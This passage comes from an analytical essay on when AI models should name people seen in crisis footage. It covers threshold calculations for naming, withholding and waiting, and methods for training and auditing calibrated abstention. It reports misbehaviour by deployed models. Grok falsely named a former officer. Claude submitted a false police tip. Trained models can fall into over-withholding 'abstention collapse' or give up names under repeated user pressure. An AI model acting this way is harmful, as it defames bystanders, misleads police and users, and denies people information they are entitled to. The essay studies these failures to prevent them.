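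| A name in the caption | Silent | May translate or reformat it; silent on whether to vouch for it | Refuse if a face is visible; no exception for captions | Refuse; no exception |
| A name found by search | Silent | Withhold private information even if it is online; silent on whether a name counts | Silent | Silent if the user sends no image |
| A name the user supplies | Silent | Silent | Discuss the person, but never confirm the match | Silent on confirming it |

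Most of the gaps in the companies' guidance are in the last three rows, which list the ways an assistant can pass on a rumour. Grok could have named Christi Hill as an officer in the Nowak footage without comparing her face with anything.

A company may have given its assistant instructions that its published documents don't mention, but outsiders can only hold it to rules they can read. OpenAI acknowledges that its public Model Spec may omit details and that its models do not yet fully follow it. Training can also produce behavior that no public document describes.

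The use policies that Google, Meta and xAI published in late 2024 and early 2025 mostly restrict the user. Google barred people from using its AI to track others without their consent, or to use biometrics without legally required consent. Meta barred users of its Llama models from processing private information about individuals, including their identity, unless they had a legal right to do so. xAI told users not to violate anyone's privacy. A company can use such terms to close an account after somebody misuses an answer, but the terms do little to protect the person in the clip when a merely curious user asks who it is and the assistant gives the wrong name.

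### Should an assistant recognise Alan Turing?

In 2023 OpenAI asked whether its models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from images, and left the question open. Turing died in 1954, and his portrait is on the British £50 note. Refusing to name him protects nobody and makes the assistant less useful to a student with an unlabelled photograph. It may also teach users to ignore refusals, since the assistant treats a request about Turing the same way as one about a frightened witness.

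OpenAI partly accepted this objection. It described its refusals for pictures of people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and planned to make them more precise. Companies seem to have taken different approaches by July 2025, when only some of the models in Max Woolf's test would name Obama.

The risk of misidentification is a better argument for the blanket rule than Turing's privacy. An assistant that names only famous people must still try to recognise everyone, because it can't tell who is famous without trying to match them to someone it remembers. If users upload 10,000 stills of private people and the assistant mistakes 1% of them for someone famous, it gives 100 wrong names. Most such mistakes would be funny in holiday pictures, but in footage of a riot the assistant might accuse a politician who wasn't there.

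That argument is a much stronger reason for caution with crisis footage than for refusing to recognise Turing. A company could let its assistant name a long-dead mathematician in a portrait, or a president at a lectern with the presidential seal, but not someone it could identify only by their appearance in a street video. The hard cases would be people such as local councillors and minor influencers, whom a model may identify unreliably and whose public role may have nothing to do with the clip.

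### What blind users asked for

The most serious objection to refusing came from blind people. Be My Eyes, which began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over video, worked with OpenAI on a tool that used GPT-4V to describe photographs. Nearly 200 people began testing it in March 2023. OpenAI reported that 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day by September.

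Testers wanted to know what they looked like, and what the people they met or saw in social media posts looked like. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the New York Times that he was disappointed when the tool stopped describing faces, because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. He could ask a volunteer instead, and no AI company's policy would stop the volunteer from answering.

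OpenAI agreed that the tool should describe faces for these users, but not name people. It said it hoped eventually to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do, while dealing with the privacy and bias risks.

The argument for equal access is very strong for descriptions and fairly strong for famous faces, which most sighted people recognise without trying. It is also strong for friends. Microsoft's Seeing AI app lets blind users teach it the faces of people they know. If a user stored 50 faces and the software had a false match rate of one in a million, it would mistake about one stranger in 20,000 for a friend. That is far safer than searching a gallery of millions of faces, and the user can ask each friend's permission first.

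The equal-access argument for naming people is much weaker for a private person in crisis footage. A sighted viewer of the station clip sees a woman shouting on the steps, but not her name. An assistant can give a blind user the same information by describing her expression, clothes and actions. Her name would be extra information that other viewers would have to look for.

A confident mistake can also do more harm to a blind user. Testers complained that the tool made basic errors, sometimes with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". A sighted user may notice that the assistant has mistaken a young man for an old one, but a blind user may have no quick way to check.

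If naming a face counts as giving out private information, then under the October 2025 Model Spec neither Be My Eyes nor OpenAI's own system messages can override the rule against it. OpenAI would then have to write any exception for blind users into the Spec itself or the detailed policies under it.

### Glasses that can see who is there

Camera glasses would let people ask "Who is this?" while the person is still in front of them. In 2013 Google refused to approve face recognition apps for its Google Glass headset. A rule for the assistant in the glasses may not be enough, because other software can identify people using only the camera's video. In 2024 two Harvard students streamed video from a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to their own program, which sent the faces to PimEyes and used a language model to extract names from the pages that came back.

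Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. But in February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its glasses, known internally as Name Tag, that would identify people through the assistant. According to the newspaper, an internal document from May 2025 described a plan to offer it first to people attending a conference for the blind. The feature would be useful to blind people, but also to everyone who bought the glasses afterwards.

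Meta was considering whether Name Tag should identify only the wearer's own contacts or also strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. If it were limited to contacts, a bystander wearing Meta's glasses at the railway station could learn the name of the woman on the steps only if they were already connected. If it included public accounts, a stranger could name her from her Instagram account before the police arrived, when there would be no caption, news report or correction to check the match against.

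## What rule should decide between naming and withholding?

An assistant with a possible name for the person in a clip can give it now, wait until somebody confirms it, or never give it. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on and why waiting is often best.

### When naming beats silence

In the station case, let p be the probability that the assistant names the man in the green jacket correctly and that everything else users will infer from its answer is true. If users will take the answer to mean "this is the attacker", p is the probability that the named man attacked somebody, which is lower than the probability that he wore the jacket.

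Let B be the net benefit of giving a right name, after subtracting the cost to the man's privacy, and let L be the harm of giving a wrong one. Silence counts as zero. The average value of naming is

pB − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero only if

p > L/(L + B).

The fraction on the right is the naming threshold. If L is 90 and B is 10, the threshold is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. The harm from one wrong name then equals the benefit of nine right ones, so an assistant that is right nine times in ten only breaks even.

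If B is zero or less, no amount of evidence is enough to justify naming someone. B is probably zero or less for the woman shouting on the station steps, because naming her would satisfy some curiosity but could do her serious harm. An assistant should therefore consider B first, since it has no reason to search for a name if even the right one would do no good.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the same fraction as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy. Naming a man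 as a violent criminal is more like starting chemotherapy, because it does severe harm if he is the wrong man. The rule also appears in tests of language models. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a scoring system that, at a 90% threshold, gives one point for a right answer and deducts nine for a wrong one.

### When waiting beats naming

Suppose the police will establish by tomorrow who the man is. An assistant that waits gives no wrong name, and it can still give the right one tomorrow. It loses only d, the cost of the delay when the name was right all along. Waiting is therefore worth p(B − d), and naming now is better only if

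pB − (1 − p)L > p(B − d).

The term pB appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p > L/(L + d).

With L at 90 and d at 1, the threshold rises from 90% to 90 ÷ 91, or 98.9%.

| Probability that the name is right | Value of naming now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −5.0 | 7.65 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 8.55 |
| 99% | 9.0 | 8.91 |

At 95%, naming the man beats saying nothing, but waiting a day is better still.

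The second threshold doesn't include B, the benefit of the public having the name, because the public gets the name either way. People who want a name published immediately therefore need to show what the public would lose by getting it tomorrow. They often argue instead that the name matters a great deal, which is an argument about B. When an armed man is on the run, waiting could lose the public nearly the whole benefit. If d, the loss from waiting, is 10, the same as B, the threshold falls back to 90%.

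Confirmation may also never come. If it comes with probability q, and the assistant stays silent without it, the threshold is L/(L + B − q(B − d)). With the same figures and a 50% chance of confirmation, the threshold is 94.2%. An assistant therefore has less reason to wait when the authorities have said they will not name anyone.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the same change in medicine. When a doctor has one last test available, the single threshold becomes two. The doctor rules the disease out below the lower threshold, treats it above the upper one, and orders the test in between. According to the study, a test is not worth ordering if the result cannot change the decision. For the assistant, the equivalent of that test is waiting for the police to confirm who someone is. Waiting has no use in the case of the woman on the steps, because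 the assistant should not name her even after the police confirm her identity, so it should not tell a user to ask about her again tomorrow.

### Who should set the values?

The values 90, 10 and 1 are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. One way to estimate them is to ask people how many correct names they would give up to prevent one wrong name. An answer of nine implies a 90% threshold, and an answer of 99 implies 99%.

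*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus in medicine on the best way to do this either, and notes that thresholds vary with how much weight individual doctors and patients give to risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how bad the patient considers the treatment's harms. That makes sense because the patient gets both the benefit and the harm. When an assistant names a stranger, the user gets the benefit but the stranger bears the harm, so the user's preferences are a poor guide to L.

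An AI company is not an ideal judge on its own, because users who want names are its customers and the people in the footage often are not. A panel that included reporters, police officers, relatives of victims and people whom crowds have wrongly accused might do better. The panel could set separate values for suspects, victims, rescuers and officers, and the company could publish them. Regulators could require a minimum threshold for accusations of crime.

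Whoever sets the values should keep them separate from the evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probabilities and the values. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it lowered its estimate of p because the accusation was serious, since L already accounts for that seriousness.

### Four possible rules

A panel can't consider every clip, so a company has to choose a rule in advance.

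The simplest rule is never to name a private person. An assistant that follows it doesn't need to estimate p, and thirty more posts from a crowd can't change its answer. It would never have named Christi Hill, a former officer who was by then a private person, as one of the officers in the Nowak footage. The rule fails worst when police have named an armed man and are warning his neighbours, because the assistant then refuses to repeat the warning. The rule amounts to assuming that B is never above zero for a private person, which is true of the woman on the steps but not of the fugitive.

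A company could instead let its assistant give a name only after official confirmation. Police can see evidence that an assistant can't, such as the rental records in the Brown case, and an identifiable authority is responsible for the decision. But officials may have their own reasons to stay silent. ProPublica reported that after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, their agency left the agents' names out of a notice about the shooting that it sent to some members of Congress. The Department of Homeland Security told FOX 9 that it "will never confirm or deny attempts to dox our law enforcement officers." An assistant that waited for confirmation would have let the department decide whether the public could learn who had fired.

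Officials also make mistakes. On the night of the Charlie Kirk shooting, Utah authorities published the full names of two people they had first taken in as suspects, although the same paragraph of the Utah Department of Public Safety's *Updates on Charlie Kirk Shooting at UVU* (2025) said neither had any current ties to the shooting. Both received threats, according to the Associated Press (2025), and the state's public safety commissioner later said they had been people of interest, not suspects. Their names had begun to circulate before the statement, so it may not have caused the threats, but it gave the names official weight. Los Angeles police, by contrast, do not release a suspect's name until officers have arrested and booked the person.

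Official confirmation of someone's identity is strong evidence, but it can be wrong, so p is still less than 1. After a car crash in December 2025, South Yorkshire Police mixed up two young men, telling one family that their 17-year-old son was dead and the other that their son was sedated in hospital, according to the IOPC's *Investigation following misidentification of two people involved in fatal Rotherham crash* (2026). *My son was wrongly identified by police after fatal crash* (Milam, 2026) reports that the families learned the truth three weeks later, when the survivor regained consciousness.

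Another rule is that the assistant names a person when independent, established news outlets do. This works even when officials haven't released the name, because reporters can examine documents and call people, as ProPublica did in the Pretti case.

The rule would have failed badly the morning after the Brown shooting. Somebody in law enforcement leaked the name of a man police had detained and would soon release. The Washington Post published it first, and outlets including CNN and the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel followed with details such as his education, work and home town, according to Defector's *Law Enforcement Teams Up With Washington Post To Make A Mess*. "It's hard to put that back in the bottle," Rhode Island's attorney general said of the name (Shea, Castro and Weisman, 2025, *We have not yet solved this case*).

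An assistant that counted outlets would have found at least three well-known ones, but they relied on anonymous officials who may all have been repeating one investigator's suspicion. The outlets correctly named the man in custody but wrongly connected him with the shooting. The police chief had said that morning that he could not confirm that the detained man was the one in the video. An assistant therefore has to check what evidence each outlet gives and which claim that evidence supports.

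The last option is to name anyone whose p is above a calibrated threshold. Of the four rules, only this one weighs the evidence and the stakes directly. An assistant using it could have accepted the court records that identified Jonathan Ross and rejected a leaked name in the Brown case, even though famous newspapers had printed it.

The rule's weakness is that the assistant has to know how reliable its own answers are. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which applies the same rule to AI systems that query medical databases, notes that the rule is optimal only for "honest probabilities". According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), models tend to overstate their confidence when they put it in words. The paper also cites an experiment in which models did not keep to the thresholds they were given. Suppose an assistant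 reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. With L at 90 and B at 10, it expects each name to be worth 5, but the real average is 7 − 27, or −20, and users would see only the confident answer.

For now, a company should probably use the threshold to choose its evidence requirements rather than let the assistant apply it to its own confidence, because people can check how often names confirmed by police, or established by reporters from documents, turned out to be right. The assistant would first ask whether naming a person in that role does any good. If it does, the assistant would accept official confirmation of both the name and the role. If officials refuse to name anyone, it would accept reports from at least two outlets that each had their own evidence. Otherwise it would withhold the name.

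### Five cases

The four rules often give different answers about the same person. In the table, the threshold rule uses honest probabilities.

| Who the user asks about | Never name a private person | Wait for official confirmation | Follow independent outlets | Use a calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, not charged | Withhold | Withhold until police name him as a suspect | Name, if outlets have their own evidence | Usually wait |
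| Victim | Withhold | Name after police do | Name after outlets do | Withhold until relatives know |
| Rescuer | Withhold | Name after police do | Name after outlets do | Wait until the rescuer agrees |
| Officer who used force | Depends on whether an officer counts as a private person | Withhold, perhaps forever | Name | Name if documents are strong and naming does good |
| Person at the user's door | Withhold | Repeat a police warning | Repeat a well-sourced warning | Usually withhold, because the name doesn't help |

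The 98.9% threshold suits an uncharged suspect better than the 90% one, because L is very high and the police will often charge or release him within days. An assistant asked about the Brown shooting that Sunday could have said that police had detained a man but charged nobody. This would have told a worried student nearly everything the police knew. If police name a suspect and ask the public to look out for him, the assistant can repeat the appeal, because delay is then harmful and he is officially a suspect.

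Naming a victim before relatives have been told can do harm even if the name is correct, so B is below zero until they know. The night after the Brown shooting, officials had not yet released the names of the two students who died. An assistant also has to check that the photograph shows the person named. After Renee Good's death, people shared a photograph of a different woman under Good's name, and one such post got more than 600,000 views, according to PolitiFact. News sites would have confirmed Good's name, but their reporting didn't show that she was the woman in the photograph.

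Crediting the wrong rescuer usually does less damage than accusing the wrong attacker. If the harm of a wrong name (L) and the benefit of a right one (B) are both 5, naming is better than silence when the assistant is more than 50% confident. But a day's delay does little harm. If that harm (d) is 0.05, naming now is better than waiting only above 99% confidence. An assistant should therefore wait even when the stakes are low. It can name the rescuer once they have given an interview under their own name.

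Whether to name an on-duty officer depends largely on what the name would achieve. In the Pretti case, state investigators complained of being blocked and the department refused to confirm any names, so B was large and q was close to zero. Strong documents were therefore enough to justify naming. B was much smaller in Southampton, where a watchdog was already investigating.

A large B can also lead to reckless naming. If the panel raised B to 30 for officers and left L at 90, the threshold would fall to 75%, and up to one in four of the people named at that level of confidence would be innocent. Anyone who finds that unacceptable, as Hill might, should conclude that L is too low.

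Suppose a user writes, "The man from the station video is outside my door. Who is he?" The user should keep the door shut and call the emergency number whatever the man's name is, so d is not as large as the urgency makes it seem. A wrong name could lead the user to attack a delivery driver. Wrongly saying that the person outside is not the man in the video could lead them to let a violent person in. The assistant also can't tell whether anyone is at the door, and if urgency were enough to get a name, people would soon learn to claim it. The assistant should give the safety advice first. If police have issued a warning about a named man, it can repeat the warning and his description, without saying that he is the person outside.

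### What a good withholding answer contains

"I can't help with that" protects the man in the clip, but it sends the user back to the thirty-one posts. A better answer gives the user what is known, who could confirm a name, where to send information and when to ask again. For the station case, it might read:

> The clip shows a man in a green jacket knocking another man to the ground, but not what happened just before. Police, who could confirm who he is, have not named anyone as of 9:40 this evening. They expect to make a statement at 8 tomorrow morning, so you can ask me again after that. If you were there or have your own video, you can send it to them through their appeal page instead of posting it.

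The time matters because the user may share a screenshot the next day, after the police have named somebody. The assistant should also suggest waiting for a confirmation only if one might come. In the Pretti case, a user told to "ask again when the department confirms it" would have waited for a confirmation that never came.

The answer leaves out any rumoured name and the roofing firm, because mentioning the firm would leave only four men to check. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), researchers gave AI models protected information and tried to extract it. The models leaked it in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those leaks were refusals that quoted the information. "I can't confirm reports that he is [name]" reveals the name in the same way. Repeating a name the user supplied tells them nothing new in a private chat, but on X it shows the name to everyone who reads the reply.

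A tip should come from the person who has the information. In October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The site filtered it out as spam before it reached detectives. If an assistant helps a witness draft a tip, the witness should decide whether to send it.

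An assistant should also choose its links with care. The Utah statement asked people to send information to an FBI page, but it also named the two people police had detained and released. Linking directly to the FBI page instead of the statement would have avoided leading potential witnesses to those names.

### Correcting a false name

Denying a false identification can clear someone, but it can also introduce their name to people who had never heard the rumour. After the Minneapolis shooting, Thompson (2026) put the false name in a headline, *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*. One of the two real men with that name told a newspaper that he didn't live in Minnesota or work for ICE, according to MPR News (2026). The headline could help both men because anyone who searches for their name can find the correction. But it also puts their name next to a killing, and a hurried reader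 may remember little else.

PolitiFact reports that the Minnesota Star Tribune, whose publisher was the other man, instead left out his name when it posted on X that the agent had no known affiliation with the newspaper. This avoided spreading his name further, but people who searched for it were less likely to find the denial.

An assistant can often avoid this dilemma because the question shows whether the user has already heard the name. Suppose 100,000 people ask who is in a clip, and 20,000 of them have heard a false name. If the assistant tells everyone that the name is wrong, the other 80,000 hear it for the first time. If 1% of them later remember it as an accusation, 800 more people will suspect the person named. If the assistant denies the name only when a user mentions it, nobody learns the name from the assistant. Some users who have heard the rumour won't mention it and so won't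 get the correction, but they will still hear that nobody has confirmed a name.

If a user asks whether Hill was one of the officers in the Nowak footage, the assistant should say clearly that she was not, that she had already left the force, and that the police federation has cleared her. Saying only that "there is no evidence that she was there" would be weaker than the facts allow. If a user asks only "Who are these officers?", the assistant shouldn't mention her. A correction can sometimes identify a person by role instead of name. In the Brown case, "Police released the man they detained on Sunday and said there was no basis to consider him a person of interest" clears the man for anyone who already knows his name.

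Public bodies also have to avoid denying the wrong names, because refusing to comment on the right one can then reveal it. The US Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) tells agencies that protect people this way to consistently refuse to confirm or deny having an investigation file on a named person, whether or not one exists. Guidance from the ICO, the British information regulator, allows public bodies to give this answer even when they hold no information.

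Ruling people out can also lead a crowd to an innocent man. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the man in the green jacket is one of the firm's four roofers, and an equal chance that he bought or borrowed the jacket. Each roofer has a 12.5% chance of being him. If an assistant correctly clears three of them, the fourth man's chance rises to 20% (12.5 ÷ 62.5). He is still four times as likely to be innocent as guilty, but a crowd that believes the attacker must work for the firm will be certain it has found him.

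People can cause the same problem by clearing themselves, because each denial leaves fewer candidates. In July 2023 the Sun accused a well-known BBC presenter of paying a young person for sexual pictures, but did not name him. Various BBC personalities felt forced to distance themselves from the story, according to CJR's *What just happened at the BBC?* (2023), and one reported a Twitter user to the police for linking him to it. Many people had already named the presenter online by the time his wife confirmed his identity a few days later. Withholding his name had protected him for those few days, but it had also exposed his colleagues to suspicion.

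An assistant can limit both risks by repeating only denials that are already public and by neither confirming nor ruling out any other name. It should also refuse to list which of the four roofers have been cleared, even if each denial is public, because the list would show the user who is left.

If the assistant named the wrong person, it should say so the next time the user raises the subject. In a public thread, the company should replace the false answer with a correction, since people who saw the first answer may return to it. In private chats, a company that keeps the history could show a notice when the user next opens the conversation, saying that the earlier identification was wrong without repeating the name.

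## How could calibrated withholding be trained and audited?

Writing a naming threshold into an assistant's instructions does little to make it comply. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. On a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 4.91% with no penalty and 20.76% with a 100-point penalty. With a penalty that large, a model should answer only when it is more than about 99% confident, yet GPT-4o still answered almost four in five questions, and it responded more to the penalty than any other model tested. On medical questions, stated penalties changed almost nothing. A company that wants its assistant to withhold weakly supported names will probably have to train it to do so.

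### A score that makes guessing a bad bet

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. To teach withholding, a company could give 1 point for a right name, 0 for withholding and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong name, where t is the naming threshold. If the name is right with probability p, naming earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

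which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty equals the ratio of harm to benefit in the naming rule, so a company that has chosen a threshold has already chosen the penalty.

| Naming threshold | Penalty for a wrong name | Average score for naming at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99 | −4 |

The idea is much older than language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who formalised the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv later studied the same trade-off in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained a separate program to predict when a question-answering system would be wrong, and the R-Tuning method taught language models to express uncertainty about questions beyond their knowledge.

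In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of ordinary AI tests. (They give the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

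Kalai and colleagues' theory suggests that models are especially likely to guess wrong about private persons. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A roofer's name may appear once or not at all. Web search helps, but they point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search is inconclusive.

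### What the experiments achieved

Even a mild penalty for wrong answers can prevent many errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a small Llama model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On one set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read, training cut the model's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, the trained model got 60.3% right but 39.5% wrong. However, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, so a model trained this way would accuse someone when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

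Training one model to follow many thresholds proved harder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, put a random threshold in each training question and penalized wrong answers accordingly. The threshold had almost no effect on the model's behavior. The model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

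*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) finds an explanation in the training method, which samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers give a wrong name and four withhold, which scores 0. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so each wrong name ends up at −1 and each withheld name at +1. With a penalty of 99, the average is −49.5 and the standard deviation is 49.5, so the results are again −1 and +1, and the model gets the same training signal at both thresholds.

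He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. Questions with high thresholds could then have dominated the training, so the team gradually shrank all the scores at those thresholds. For example, at t = 0.99, multiplying by 1 − t turns 1, 0 and −99 into 0.01, 0 and −0.99, which leaves the best choice unchanged.

The small model learned to follow the threshold. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 90% target, it was therefore still wrong on about one in five of the questions it answered. On competition mathematics, it generally met its targets, even at 95%, which was beyond its training range. On a test of obscure facts, where it knew under 5% of the answers, it missed its targets by an average of 38 percentage points. Naming a stranger is much more like recalling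 an obscure fact than solving a maths problem. The study did not test a 99% target.

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence and let a separate rule compare that confidence with the threshold. Wu and colleagues averaged the threshold-based scores over all thresholds, which gives a score of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time scores best by stating 80% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) proves that a family of such scores resists gaming, in a weak sense that the paper defines.

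Having a model state its confidence suits decisions about naming people, because a company could set different thresholds for suspects and rescuers without retraining the model. But the stated confidence has to be precise at the top of the scale. In tests by He and colleagues, a model that had learned to state its confidence used only steps of 10 percentage points, so it could not express the difference between 90% and 99%.

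The company could also leave the assistant unchanged and train a second model to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues tested this on trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The trained selector showed 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's own confidence, and the share of shown answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. They also tried training the answering model itself, but this did not consistently improve results.

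The selector did not transfer well to a second set of questions. At the 85% threshold, 33.8% of the answers it let through were wrong, and always abstaining would have scored better. A selector trained on past shootings could fail similarly at the next riot, so a company would have to test it on kinds of events missing from its training.

### Whether the name is proper comes first

All these scores are based on the assumption that a correct answer is desirable. Suppose an assistant is 99.5% sure who the woman shouting on the station steps is. At a threshold of 99%, naming her scores (0.995 − 0.99)/0.01, or 0.5 points on average, and withholding her name scores zero. Training on these scores would teach the assistant to name her, and better evidence would make it do so more often.

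The scoring therefore has to depend first on whether any name is proper:

| What the assistant does | A name would be proper | No name would be proper |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right name | 1 | −99 |
| Gives a wrong name | −99 | −99 |
| Withholds | 0 | 0 |

The score of −99 for a correct but improper name is illustrative. Any negative score makes withholding the best choice at every level of confidence, although a larger penalty discourages carelessness more. A score of zero would not be enough, because the assistant would then lose nothing by naming her.

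The panel that sets the values for harm and benefit could also decide which column each case belongs in. The right column can change during an event. For example, naming a dead man may be improper until the next morning, when his relatives know and the police have released his name. The panel should judge the case at each moment by what an assistant could have known then, since the later outcome might make a reckless answer look sensible.

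When the assistant should not name the person, training should also compare its replies to correct and incorrect guesses at the name, and penalise any difference.

### Replaying an event hour by hour

Training needs cases in which somebody now knows the truth but the assistant does not. A company could build these by replaying past events. It would collect the posts, news stories and police statements about an event, record when each appeared, and choose a moment to stop the clock. The assistant's search tool would return only material published by then, and the scoring would use what courts, police or reporters established later. The Brown University shooting might supply these cases:

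| Moment | What a search could find | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, after the leak | A detained man's name in well-known newspapers; a police chief who could not confirm that he was the man in the video | Police have detained a man but charged nobody; no name |
| Monday evening | Posts comparing a student's gait with the gunman's | Police have released the man they detained and named no one else; no name |
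| After police name the gunman | An official name, with the evidence behind it | The gunman's name and its source |

The same question has different correct answers at different hours, so to score well the assistant has to learn what changed rather than memorise a name or always withhold it.

A model's training data may include the outcome of a famous case. A model trained on reports of who carried out the Boston bombing will reject the false accusation against Sunil Tripathi without weighing the evidence. To prevent this, the company could use events that happened after the model's training data ends, or replace every name, place and face with an invented one. Replacing them also avoids building a collection of false accusations against real people.

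Missing evidence is harder to fix. Grok's false post about Christi Hill has disappeared from X, as have, probably, many of the posts that misled people in earlier cases. An archive collected a year later would contain too many corrections and too few rumours, so it would make the decision on the first evening look easier than it was. Somebody has to save the material as it appears and record the order in which a search would have shown it.

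If a company replays only famous mistakes, the assistant will learn that a circulating name is always wrong. It also needs ordinary cases in which police named the right person within hours, and a few in which a crowd correctly identified the person before police did. Some cases are never resolved. No authority has named the officers in the Nowak footage, but a replay could still penalise the assistant for giving either of the two names known to be false.

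### How training could go wrong

A model can avoid every penalty by withholding every name. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this problem in *Honesty Is a Race*, using grade-school maths problems that their model got right about 70% of the time before training. They gave the model a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a separate reward for a right answer, which creates the same kind of incentive as penalising mistakes. When the fixed reward was too high compared with the average reward for answering, training could produce a model that answered at most 20% of the test problems. Training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others, so a model that learns to abstain on hard questions can start abstaining on easy ones.

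Such a model may be unable to recover. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse", after which all the sampled answers to a question are the same and learning stops. If all eight answers withhold the name, they all score zero, and the model gets no signal that naming would have scored 1. A penalty of 99 makes this a serious risk. On logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov avoided a related collapse by rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model had improved. For naming, a company might similarly start with a low penalty and raise it gradually, while including many cases where giving the name is clearly appropriate.

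An assistant can also withhold a name at first but give it when the user insists. If each request has a 5% chance of succeeding, a user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting the name (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The replays should therefore include users who plead, claim to be police officers or say they already know. The score should stay the same however often they ask, unless they supply new evidence. An assistant that never changed its answer would fail too, because a user may be the first to tell it that police have just made a statement.

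It is harder to train a model not to count copied posts as extra evidence, because the most copied name in an archive is often right. Once police name someone, thousands of people repeat the name. A model rewarded only for right answers will therefore learn to count copies. The company could show the model the same event twice, once with a single post and once with a thousand copies of it, and penalise any change in its answer. The company could then replace one copy with a report based on court records, which should change the answer.

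Grok made a similar mistake with a video of a fire in Glasgow. When a user asked about the video, Grok repeated a false claim from a post on X that it showed Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Grok also insisted that a genuine photograph of the fire was AI-generated, so making it more sceptical in general would not have solved the problem.

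Even when an answer leaves out a name, the user may still see it in the title or address of a linked page, or in a search query that the app displays while the assistant works. If the company scores only the final text, training won't discourage these leaks. In a replay, the company knows every name in circulation, so a simple program can look for those names in everything the user sees. Indirect clues, such as the roofing firm's town and trade, need another test. The company could give a second model a search tool and measure how much more often it identifies the man with the answer than without it.

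### What an audit should measure

A company that trains an assistant on these cases has an interest in reporting that the training worked. An outside auditor would need several measures, because an assistant can improve on one by getting worse on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong-name rate | Wrong names, both as a share of all requests and as a share of the names given |
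| Improper-name rate | Right names given when no name was proper, as a share of such requests |
| Over-withholding | Names withheld, as a share of requests where the name was well established and proper to give |
| False-confirmation rate | Answers that affirm or assume a false name, as a share of the requests that supply one |
| Gaps between groups | The difference in each rate by the user's language and by the age, sex and background of the person shown |
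| Time to correction | The time from the first reliable public correction until the assistant stops giving the false name |

An audit should report wrong names both as a share of all requests and as a share of the names given. If an assistant gives 20 names in 1,000 requests and five are wrong, it errs on only 0.5% of requests, but a quarter of the names it gives are wrong. Auditors can't tell from a refusal rate alone, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-4V, what share of the names given are wrong or how often the assistant withholds names it should give.

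An auditor testing for false confirmations should phrase the question in several ways, such as "Is this [name]?" and "Why did [name] attack him?", which assumes the identification is correct. NewsGuard's August 2025 test of chatbots is a model for this. TechBriefly (2025) reports that NewsGuard's researchers put ten false claims to the chatbots using three kinds of prompt, one of which assumed that the claim was true.

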